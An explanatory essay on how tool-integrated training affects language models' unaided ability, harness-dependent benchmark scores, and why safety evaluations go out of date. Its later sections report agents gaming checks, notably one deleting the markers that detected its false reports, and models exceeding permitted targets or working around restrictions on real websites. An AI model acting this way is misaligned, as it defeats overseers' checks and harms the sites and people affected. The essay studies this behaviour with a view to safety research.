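Lin and Xu's argument starts from a model's support, the set of texts it has some chance of producing in response to a question. Reinforcement learning can't reward a solution the model never produces. According to a theorem by other researchers that Lin and Xu build on, training a text-only model with rewards for correct answers can't take it outside its original support.

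Language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the useful version of the idea sets a threshold *ε*:

supp<sub>*ε*</sub>(*p*) = {*y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ *ε*}

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a text and *p* gives the model's probabilities. To prove that a tool enlarges this set, Lin and Xu imagine a tool that assigns each input a random string of *m* bits and always returns the same string for the same input. A model with the tool can look the string up, while a model without it has to guess:

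*p*<sub>text</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>tool</sub>(*y* | *x*) × 2<sup>−*m*</sup>

If *m* is 20 and the model with the tool produces the solution half the time, the model without it does so about once in two million attempts. With a threshold of one in a thousand, only the model with the tool has the solution in its support.

The proof also has to show that the model with the tool keeps all its old solutions. Lin and Xu point out that the model can always ignore the tool, but this only keeps the probability of each old solution above zero. If the model becomes more likely to call the tool, the probabilities of some old solutions could fall below the threshold.

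The theorem assumes the same language model with and without the tool, so the whole advantage disappears when the tool is removed. It doesn't show whether training with a tool changes what the model can do alone. The same is true of the proof that models can look up more facts than they can memorise.

A model can work through a real calculation in writing, which it can't do with the imaginary tool. Lin and Xu reply that the model may run out of room. A program that repeats a check ten million times takes a few dozen tokens (words or pieces of words) to write, but describing every check takes many millions. Their experiments limited each response to 16,384 tokens. Even at ten tokens each, checking the 10,000 polygons in words would take 100,000 tokens. For any limit, some problems are large enough that the program fits but the written-out checks do not.

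This second argument compares the same method in code and in words. A model without tools might still find a different method, such as the short solution to the polygon problem.

Lin and Xu tested the theory with Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. They trained it on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter and compared it with the original model working in text alone. The table gives the percentage of problems that each solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

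| Test | One attempt, trained with tools | One attempt, original | 256 attempts, trained with tools | 256 attempts, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3 | 35.9 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The tool-trained model had both extra training and an interpreter, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model on the same problems, but they used the original model in the comparison over 256 attempts. They didn't test the tool-trained model without its interpreter.

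The tool-trained model led by about nine percentage points after 256 attempts even on the problems that another AI model had rated as least suited to an algorithm. It sometimes used code to test a conjecture on small cases before looking for a proof, which suggests that the interpreter complemented its reasoning. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage early tool calls, the model ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy did not change significantly.

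### Gains in other subjects

Training with a tool on one subject can raise scores in others. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a code interpreter on mathematics problems only, then tested them on three sets of questions that also covered subjects such as physics, biology and business. The table gives average accuracy on those sets.

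| Model | Starting model, no tools | Starting model, with tools | Tool-trained, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 44.7% | 38.7% | 53.2% |
| 32 billion weights | 51.8% | 46.6% | 62.0% |

The starting models performed worse when given an interpreter, so using one well is evidently a skill they had to learn. Chen and colleagues conclude that this skill carries over between subjects. But they did not test the trained models without tools, and a model given the same mathematics training in text alone might also have improved in other subjects. The gains therefore show that the models became more capable with tools, but how much the tool contributed is uncertain.

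*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports further gains from a training recipe that used only mathematics, tested on models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights. The largest gain was 14.5 points, when the smaller model's score on FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems, rose from 27.5% to 42.0%. Both models gained just over 4 points on questions that depend more on scientific knowledge, and they gained 4.2 and 11.7 points on programming problems. The starting models had no tools in these tests and the trained models apparently did, so the gains again concern assisted ability.

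### What remained without the interpreter

Cheng and colleagues also tested their models without tools. They first trained the smaller model to imitate a larger model's solutions. When every solution used tools, the smaller model's accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. In 44% of cases, it reached the length limit before finishing.

In one such case, the model wrote a program with no tool to run it, made up the output and reasoned from it. It ended by repeating almost the same line more than 1,500 times. The model had learned to delegate a step to a tool and kept doing so when the tool was unavailable. This is direct evidence that learning to use an outside resource can displace the ability to work without it.

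When Cheng and colleagues mixed text-only solutions into the training data, unaided accuracy on BeyondAIME recovered to 49.0%. They then used reinforcement learning on 4,325 problems, each in one version with tools and one without. The table gives percentage accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Test | 4B: start, no tools | 4B: trained, no tools | 4B: trained, with tools | 30B: start, no tools | 30B: trained, no tools | 30B: trained, with tools |
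|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 57.0 | 61.0 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

Both models ended up slightly better without tools on most of the tests, and much better with them. So training with tools doesn't necessarily weaken a model. But half of the reinforcement learning problems were text-only, and practice on those may explain the entire improvement without tools.

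### Right answers with weaker reasoning

Access to a tool can change how a model reasons even when its training stays the same. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with and without a code interpreter. They used 1,000 competition problems for which code is helpful but not enough on its own.

Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues examined the reasoning behind correct answers, they found fewer arithmetic errors, but nearly all the models made more errors of logic, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies. Solutions with code also left out slightly more of the steps in a reference solution, 48.8% compared with 46.2%. The researchers call this tool-induced myopia, because the models narrow their reasoning to what the tool can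 compute. For example, a model might check many cases by computer and treat the result as proof of a general rule.

The average effect was small and varied between models. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the solution without tools in 52.4% of comparisons overall, but it preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with tools 58.6% of the time. The reasoning also tended to get worse as models made more calls, although harder problems may have caused both the extra calls and the errors. A valid solution that uses a different approach from the reference solution will seem to be missing steps.

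Fatahi Bayat and colleagues partly corrected the problem in one model, GPT-4.1, by training it to prefer solutions that use code to support an argument. The model then left out fewer steps, and its accuracy with tools rose slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%. The weaker reasoning is therefore at least partly a habit that training can change. The study provides little evidence about lasting loss of skill, because the same models reasoned better as soon as the interpreter was removed.

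Rewarding only the final answer can encourage this kind of reliance. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that such training raised the number of rounds of tool calls from 2.2 to 6.8 in a model with 7 billion weights. A reliable tool makes a correct answer more likely, and an unnecessary call lowers the reward only if the training penalises it.

### Turning help into unaided skill

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, added such a penalty, but only for correct solutions to problems that the model finds fairly easy. The model tries each problem 16 times, and the penalty applies if more than a fifth of the attempts succeed. A correct attempt that makes *N* calls, out of at most four, loses

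*λ* × sin(π*N*/8)

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Two calls lose about 71% of the maximum and four lose all of it. A further rule limits the penalty's influence. Without it, when every attempt at a problem is correct, the algorithm would treat a correct answer with more calls than average as a failure.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger of Fang and Sun's two models went from an average of 0.83 interpreter calls per problem to 0.02, while its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. When they blocked all tool calls, training with the penalty produced a score 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than ordinary tool training did.

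That test has only 30 problems, so the lead amounts to about one and a half problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each. Some of the lead may also reflect wasted tokens, because a model that still tried to call the interpreter got only a message to continue without it, and the useless code counted towards a limit of 4,096 tokens. Both versions had trained with tools, so the result shows that a penalty reduces dependence on tools, but not that the model learned more from training with tools than it would have from text-only practice.

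Other methods withdraw the help gradually. *Harness Annealing* (2026) does this with an agent's harness, the software around a model that organises its work and checks its answers. Training starts with demonstrations under a strong harness, then adds demonstrations under weaker ones, while the model learns to make the harness's decisions itself.

*Tool-to-Self* (2026) trains a model with visual tools, such as one that enlarges part of an image, and makes them available less and less often. The model learns to predict what the tools would have shown. Across 13 tests, the resulting model did better without tools than most rival methods did with them. Ordinary tool training taught models to work without tools only incidentally and unreliably.

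*Tool-to-Self* also finds that the model can learn to do without the enlarged view only if it can recover the detail from its own encoding of the original image. Practice cannot restore detail that the encoding has lost. Similarly, a model cannot learn to do without a search engine that returns today's news, because it does not already contain that information.

The word "internalised" doesn't always mean that a model can work without tools. In *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model memorises the instructions for its tools so that it no longer has to read them, but it still calls the tools.

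### Equal training with and without tools

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports an experiment close to the matched one proposed earlier for simulated agents. It used two copies of each of two vision models. During 200 steps of training, one copy could crop and enlarge images and the other could not. At 21 points during training, both copies had nearly the same accuracy when tested without the tool. Having the tool during training therefore made little difference to how well the models performed without it.

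*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found a slight benefit from training with tools. One visual agent had tools during training, used them about 20% of the time early on and later stopped using them. An otherwise identical agent without tools reached 58.1% accuracy, 1.1% below the first. The paper suggests that the tools acted as scaffolding by letting the first agent see more solutions early on. But a gap this small could easily come from chance differences between two training runs.

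In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), language models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights scored about the same on standard tests without tools as they had before tool training. They also remained fairly accurate when a tool was broken. When it returned garbled text, the larger model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points to 78.0%.

| Study | Models that improved or changed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Xu | Tool-trained, tested with tools | Starting model, without tools |
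| Chen and colleagues | Tool-trained, with tools | Starting model, with and without tools |
| Cheng and colleagues, mathematics | Tool-trained, with and without tools | Starting model, without tools |
| Cheng and colleagues, other subjects | Tool-trained, apparently with tools | Starting model, without tools |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | Existing models, with tools | The same models, without tools |
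| Fang and Sun | Tool-trained with a penalty, without tools | Tool-trained with no penalty, without tools |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | Tool-trained, without tools (no change) | Starting model, without tools |
| *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* | Tool-trained, without tools (no clear difference) | Equal training without tools, tested without tools |
| *Diversity Over Frequency* | Tool-trained, tools available but no longer in use | Equal training without tools, tested without tools |

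The large gains are in tests with tools. When both models work without tools, the differences are small, except for the larger drop in performance that Cheng and colleagues found after training only on solutions with tools.

Some studies report only the gap between a model's scores with and without tools, which can mislead readers. *PRIOR* (2026) measures this gap on 6,431 questions for each trained model. Suppose a model scores 70 with tools and 60 without. Training could double the gap by raising the score with tools to 80 or by lowering the score without tools to 50. Only the second change is a loss of unaided ability, so readers need both scores to interpret the gap.

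### From small models to large ones

Most of the language models trained in these experiments have 3 to 8 billion weights. Small models probably gain more from using a tool, because their own answers are wrong more often. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, smaller models increased their tool use especially fast. A larger model that can already solve most of its training problems gains less from using a tool, so it may lose less skill.

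But larger models also take on longer tasks, and developers may train them with tools for far more than 200 steps. A loss too small to notice in a short experiment could then build up. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes, unaided accuracy on the five mathematics tests rose by an average of 2.0 points in the smaller model and 3.6 in the larger. This is mildly reassuring, but both models had text-only practice, and the larger one uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time.

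The small-model results are therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how much a large model would lose. A model of any size that practises only with an interpreter could learn to rely on output it won't have without one, and text-only practice is a plausible safeguard. It is uncertain how much text-only practice a much larger model would need. That would depend on how long the model trained with tools and how much of the work the tools did.

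## What follows for advanced AI systems that use tools

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness (the software around the model) and 70.3% with another (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The test consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It is therefore harder to say what the most advanced models can do unaided.

### What a gap between two scores measures

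The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The harness behind the 100% score also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history of the game when it grows too long. This second harness doesn't add a calculator or a code interpreter, so the gap of 29.7 points measures how much the model gains from a better record of its reasoning. Clark and Chalmers might well count that record as part of the model's mind, as they did Otto's notebook.

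ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses in more detail for the previous version of the model. The table gives that version's score at each setting for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
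| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points under the standard harness but only 1.9 under the other. The other harness's better record seems to have substituted for reasoning effort, although its scores were so close to 100% that more effort could add little.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol had access to its recent moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%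 to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with their reasoning retained, so a test should retain it too. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, answered that a standard approach without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes both kinds of score. The choice of harness can change which model looks best. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% on an adapted one.

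The lower score reflects the lack of memory as well as the model's own ability. A chess player who forgot every plan after each move would play badly, mostly because of the forgetting. The higher score is a better guide to what the model will do for its users, who get the version with memory. The standard score is more useful for measuring how well a model chooses what to write down.

### Exam scores with and without tools

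Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects, gives a more conventional comparison. The scores below are the developers' own figures, as reported by R&D World (2026) and Vellum. GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's model and the others are Anthropic's.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
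| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

The models that know more gain less from tools. This is only partly because they have fewer wrong answers left to correct, since tools also closed a smaller share of the gap to a perfect score, about 18% for GPT-5.5 and about 10% for Fable 5.1. Perhaps the stronger models already know much of what they would look up, in which case tools act partly as a substitute for knowledge. Or the remaining questions may be ones that a search engine and an interpreter can't help with.

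The five strongest models' scores span 1.4 points with tools and 4.3 points without them. At this level, a score based on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about one point, so the scores with tools barely separate the models. Someone who saw only those scores could miss a real difference in unaided ability.

As *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the setup, "with tools" meant that Mythos Preview could search the web, fetch web pages, run code, and also summarise its work every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. Part of the gain may therefore come from being able to work for longer. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check for answers copied from them and mark those wrong. Without these checks, some of the gain could have come from finding the answers online.

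Both columns describe the same finished models, so none of these gaps shows what training with tools did to them.

### Why a safety test can go out of date

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, before releasing them. If a model scores low on such a test because its harness is poor, the result holds only until someone writes a better harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how quickly this can happen. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same weights had scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

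Some of that rise comes from how Zeng and colleagues calculated the score. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, they ran the game again with more reasoning and kept the better result. If a model scores 100 on a game half the time and 60 the other half, its true average is 80. Rerunning the bad attempts and keeping the better result raises that average to 90, even if the model gets no better. The games were also public, so the designers could adjust the harness to suit them. But these advantages are unlikely to account for most of the 82-point rise.

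Tests of hacking ability have the same problem as tests that use puzzle games, but hacking can do harm. Small improvements in tools matter most in long tasks, where every step has to work. If a model completes each of 20 steps with a probability of 0.9, it finishes the whole task 12% of the time. A tool that raises the probability to 0.98 raises the success rate to 67%. A tester who saw the model succeed 12% of the time might reasonably conclude that it was unreliable, and a programmer could then make it much more reliable by adding the better tool, without retraining it.

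Tests of behaviour can go out of date too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but zero in 100 attempts, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and a new tool may let a model get past a restriction in a way the test didn't include.

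A developer should therefore record the harness, tools and time allowed along with each safety result, and repeat the test after a major change to any of them. Retesting is harder when the developer publishes the model's weights, because other people can then build tools the developer never sees. The best it can do is test with the strongest tools available and leave a safety margin for better ones.

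### Agents that make their own tools

Models now write some of these tools themselves. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no interpreter or scratch pad.

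Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, did something similar with an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on limited hardware. Each agent tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, then saved the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts in files it could reread after its earlier work had left its context window. The best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, with no training on the test games. Frieder credits many small design choices rather than any single component, so we can't tell from the score how much the saved scripts contributed.

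The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by letting selection act on an agent's tools over many generations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one programming agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The process then repeats four steps:

1. The program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
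2. The agent reads a record of its failures and proposes a change to its own code.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on programming problems, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools, a way to generate several solutions and choose between them, and a history of failed attempts. Two simpler versions improved less. In one, the agent that proposed the changes never improved, and the other kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

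The scores are no longer impressive, since R&D World lists 95.5% for Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the test. It matters more that the agents improved only through changes to the code around the language model. The model's weights were frozen, so its unaided ability did not change. The test problems and the rule for choosing parents were also fixed.

Zhang and colleagues developed the improved tools with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini also did better with them. A good tool set can apparently transfer from one model to another.

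*Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, removes one of the fixed parts. In the earlier system, an agent that became better at programming also became better at changing itself, because changing itself was a programming task. Getting better at a task such as reviewing scientific papers would not have the same effect. A hyperagent therefore combines the part that does the task with the part that makes improvements, and can rewrite both. These agents invented ways to remember past results and track their own progress that carried over to other kinds of task.

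This process resembles half of the feedback between tools and brains that Washburn proposed. Better tools help the agents make still better tools, but the model, which corresponds to the brain, stays the same.

Frieder's system suggests how developers could complete the feedback cycle, in which a model learns from its successes with tools and then builds better ones. The system records exactly what the agents write as they work, so that he can use the records for further training. One entry in each competition used weights trained by reinforcement learning.

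### Passive tools, bounded services and agents

People argued about whether AI systems should act for themselves long before any could do so well. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. A map program is a tool because it displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought that a very powerful AI could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some purpose, explain the calculation and the alternatives, and leave the action to a person, whereas an agent would carry out the action itself.

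Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that passive systems would lose to agents for two reasons. First, people are slow, so a system that must wait for them is worth less economically. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to examine, which calculations to run and which outside resources to consult will learn more from the same effort than one that cannot.

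A guessing game shows the advantage of choosing which questions to ask. A player has to find a hidden cutoff between 1 and 1,024 by learning whether individual numbers fall below it. If the player picks the numbers, they can halve the range each time and find the cutoff in 10 questions. If the numbers are random, the player has to wait for the two on either side of the cutoff, which takes about 1,500 numbers on average. The player doesn't have to be cleverer to gain this advantage, though the gap is rarely this wide in practice because useful questions are harder to identify.

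The engineer Eric Drexler defended another alternative to agents in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and others might develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, without any one system pursuing its own goals across all human affairs. Drexler's services can act and learn, so Branwen's argument about choosing data is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's map program than to them.

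As of 2026, Branwen's economic prediction looks largely right. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in forms, updating customer records and testing software. It reports that in simulations Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use. If such a task took 200 actions and a person spent 15 seconds approving each one, approval would add another 50 minutes. Most customers will not want to spend that time on routine work, although they may well want to approve a payment or an irreversible deletion.

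His claim about intelligence has some support from ARC-AGI-3, where agents have to explore to learn the rules. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for a paper on letting a model search its full history with code. But neither result compares a model that chose its own information with the same model given equally useful information by someone else.

Drexler's picture has also held up in part, since Frieder's agents operate inside a bounded service. They choose their own experiments, but they work without internet access on fixed hardware and have nine hours for all the ARC-AGI-3 games. These limits restrain a system only if it complies with them or can't get around them, and whether it complies depends on what its training rewarded.

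### What else gets selected

Training that rewards success with outside resources can also reinforce unwanted habits. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues asked the agents to stop falsely reporting that they had used tools. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports.

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for how such traits spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

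A much simpler model than theirs shows the basic reason. Training consists of *T* rounds divided equally among *N* environments. A trick that works in only one environment earns an advantage of *s* each time that environment comes up, while a general strategy earns a smaller advantage of *g* in every environment. By the end, they have accumulated

trick: *sT*/*N*  general strategy: *gT*

With *s* = 1, *g* = 0.2 and 100 rounds, the trick scores 50 and the general strategy scores 20 when there are two environments. With ten environments, the general strategy still scores 20, but the trick scores only 10. The general strategy scores higher once the number of environments, *N*, exceeds *s*/*g*, which is 5 here.

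If tools raise ability only under certain conditions, variety in training is valuable because it makes narrow tricks fail. It also favors habits that help on every task, such as checking one's work, reading error messages carefully, and looking for another route when the obvious one is closed. Unfortunately, working out what the grader rewards is also such a habit. And a training program can't easily select for persistence at obstacles without also selecting for persistence at those that someone put there on purpose.

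Whether the unwanted habit spreads depends on how often the grader catches it. If getting round a restriction earns 1 point when the grader misses it and loses 4 when the grader catches it, the habit lowers the model's average score once the grader catches more than a fifth of cases. The penalty must also apply in most environments, because a model might otherwise learn to follow restrictions only where it can detect a test.

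Current models show signs of having learned to please graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression of a released model, and he can't tell which part of its training caused this.

### Models that worked around restrictions on real websites

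In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites while Anthropic was testing its models and using them for its own work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

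One would expect this behaviour if training had rewarded models for getting past obstacles, but Anthropic's account does not establish that training with many tools caused it. The models might have picked up the habit from any training that rewarded finished tasks, or from human writing about people who find a way round the rules. They might also have misunderstood what they had permission to do. They could not have done anything to a website without tools, but access to tools does not explain why they were inclined to act this way.

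OpenAI's test of unauthorised targets suggests that skill with tools doesn't inevitably lead to the behaviour seen in GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models use tools extensively, and the newer, more capable one showed the behaviour less often.

To find out whether tool-rich training is a cause, researchers would have to start with identical copies of one model and give them equal amounts of training:

| | Few kinds of task | Many kinds of task |
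|---|---|---|
| **No tools in training** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Tools in training** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All four groups would then get the same unfamiliar tools in a sealed copy of the web, along with tasks that they could finish only by ignoring a clear restriction. The groups new to tools would first need a short lesson in using them, or they might respect the restriction only because they didn't know how to get past it. If tools were the cause, groups 3 and 4 would work around restrictions more often than groups 1 and 2. If variety mattered more, as the framework by van der Weij and colleagues suggests it might, groups 2 and 4 would do so more often.

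The experiment would have to be large if the behaviour is rare. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 attempts per group, spread over several separately trained models. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a penalty for ignoring restrictions. If the penalty removed the difference between the groups, developers could keep the tools and the variety and change only what they reward.
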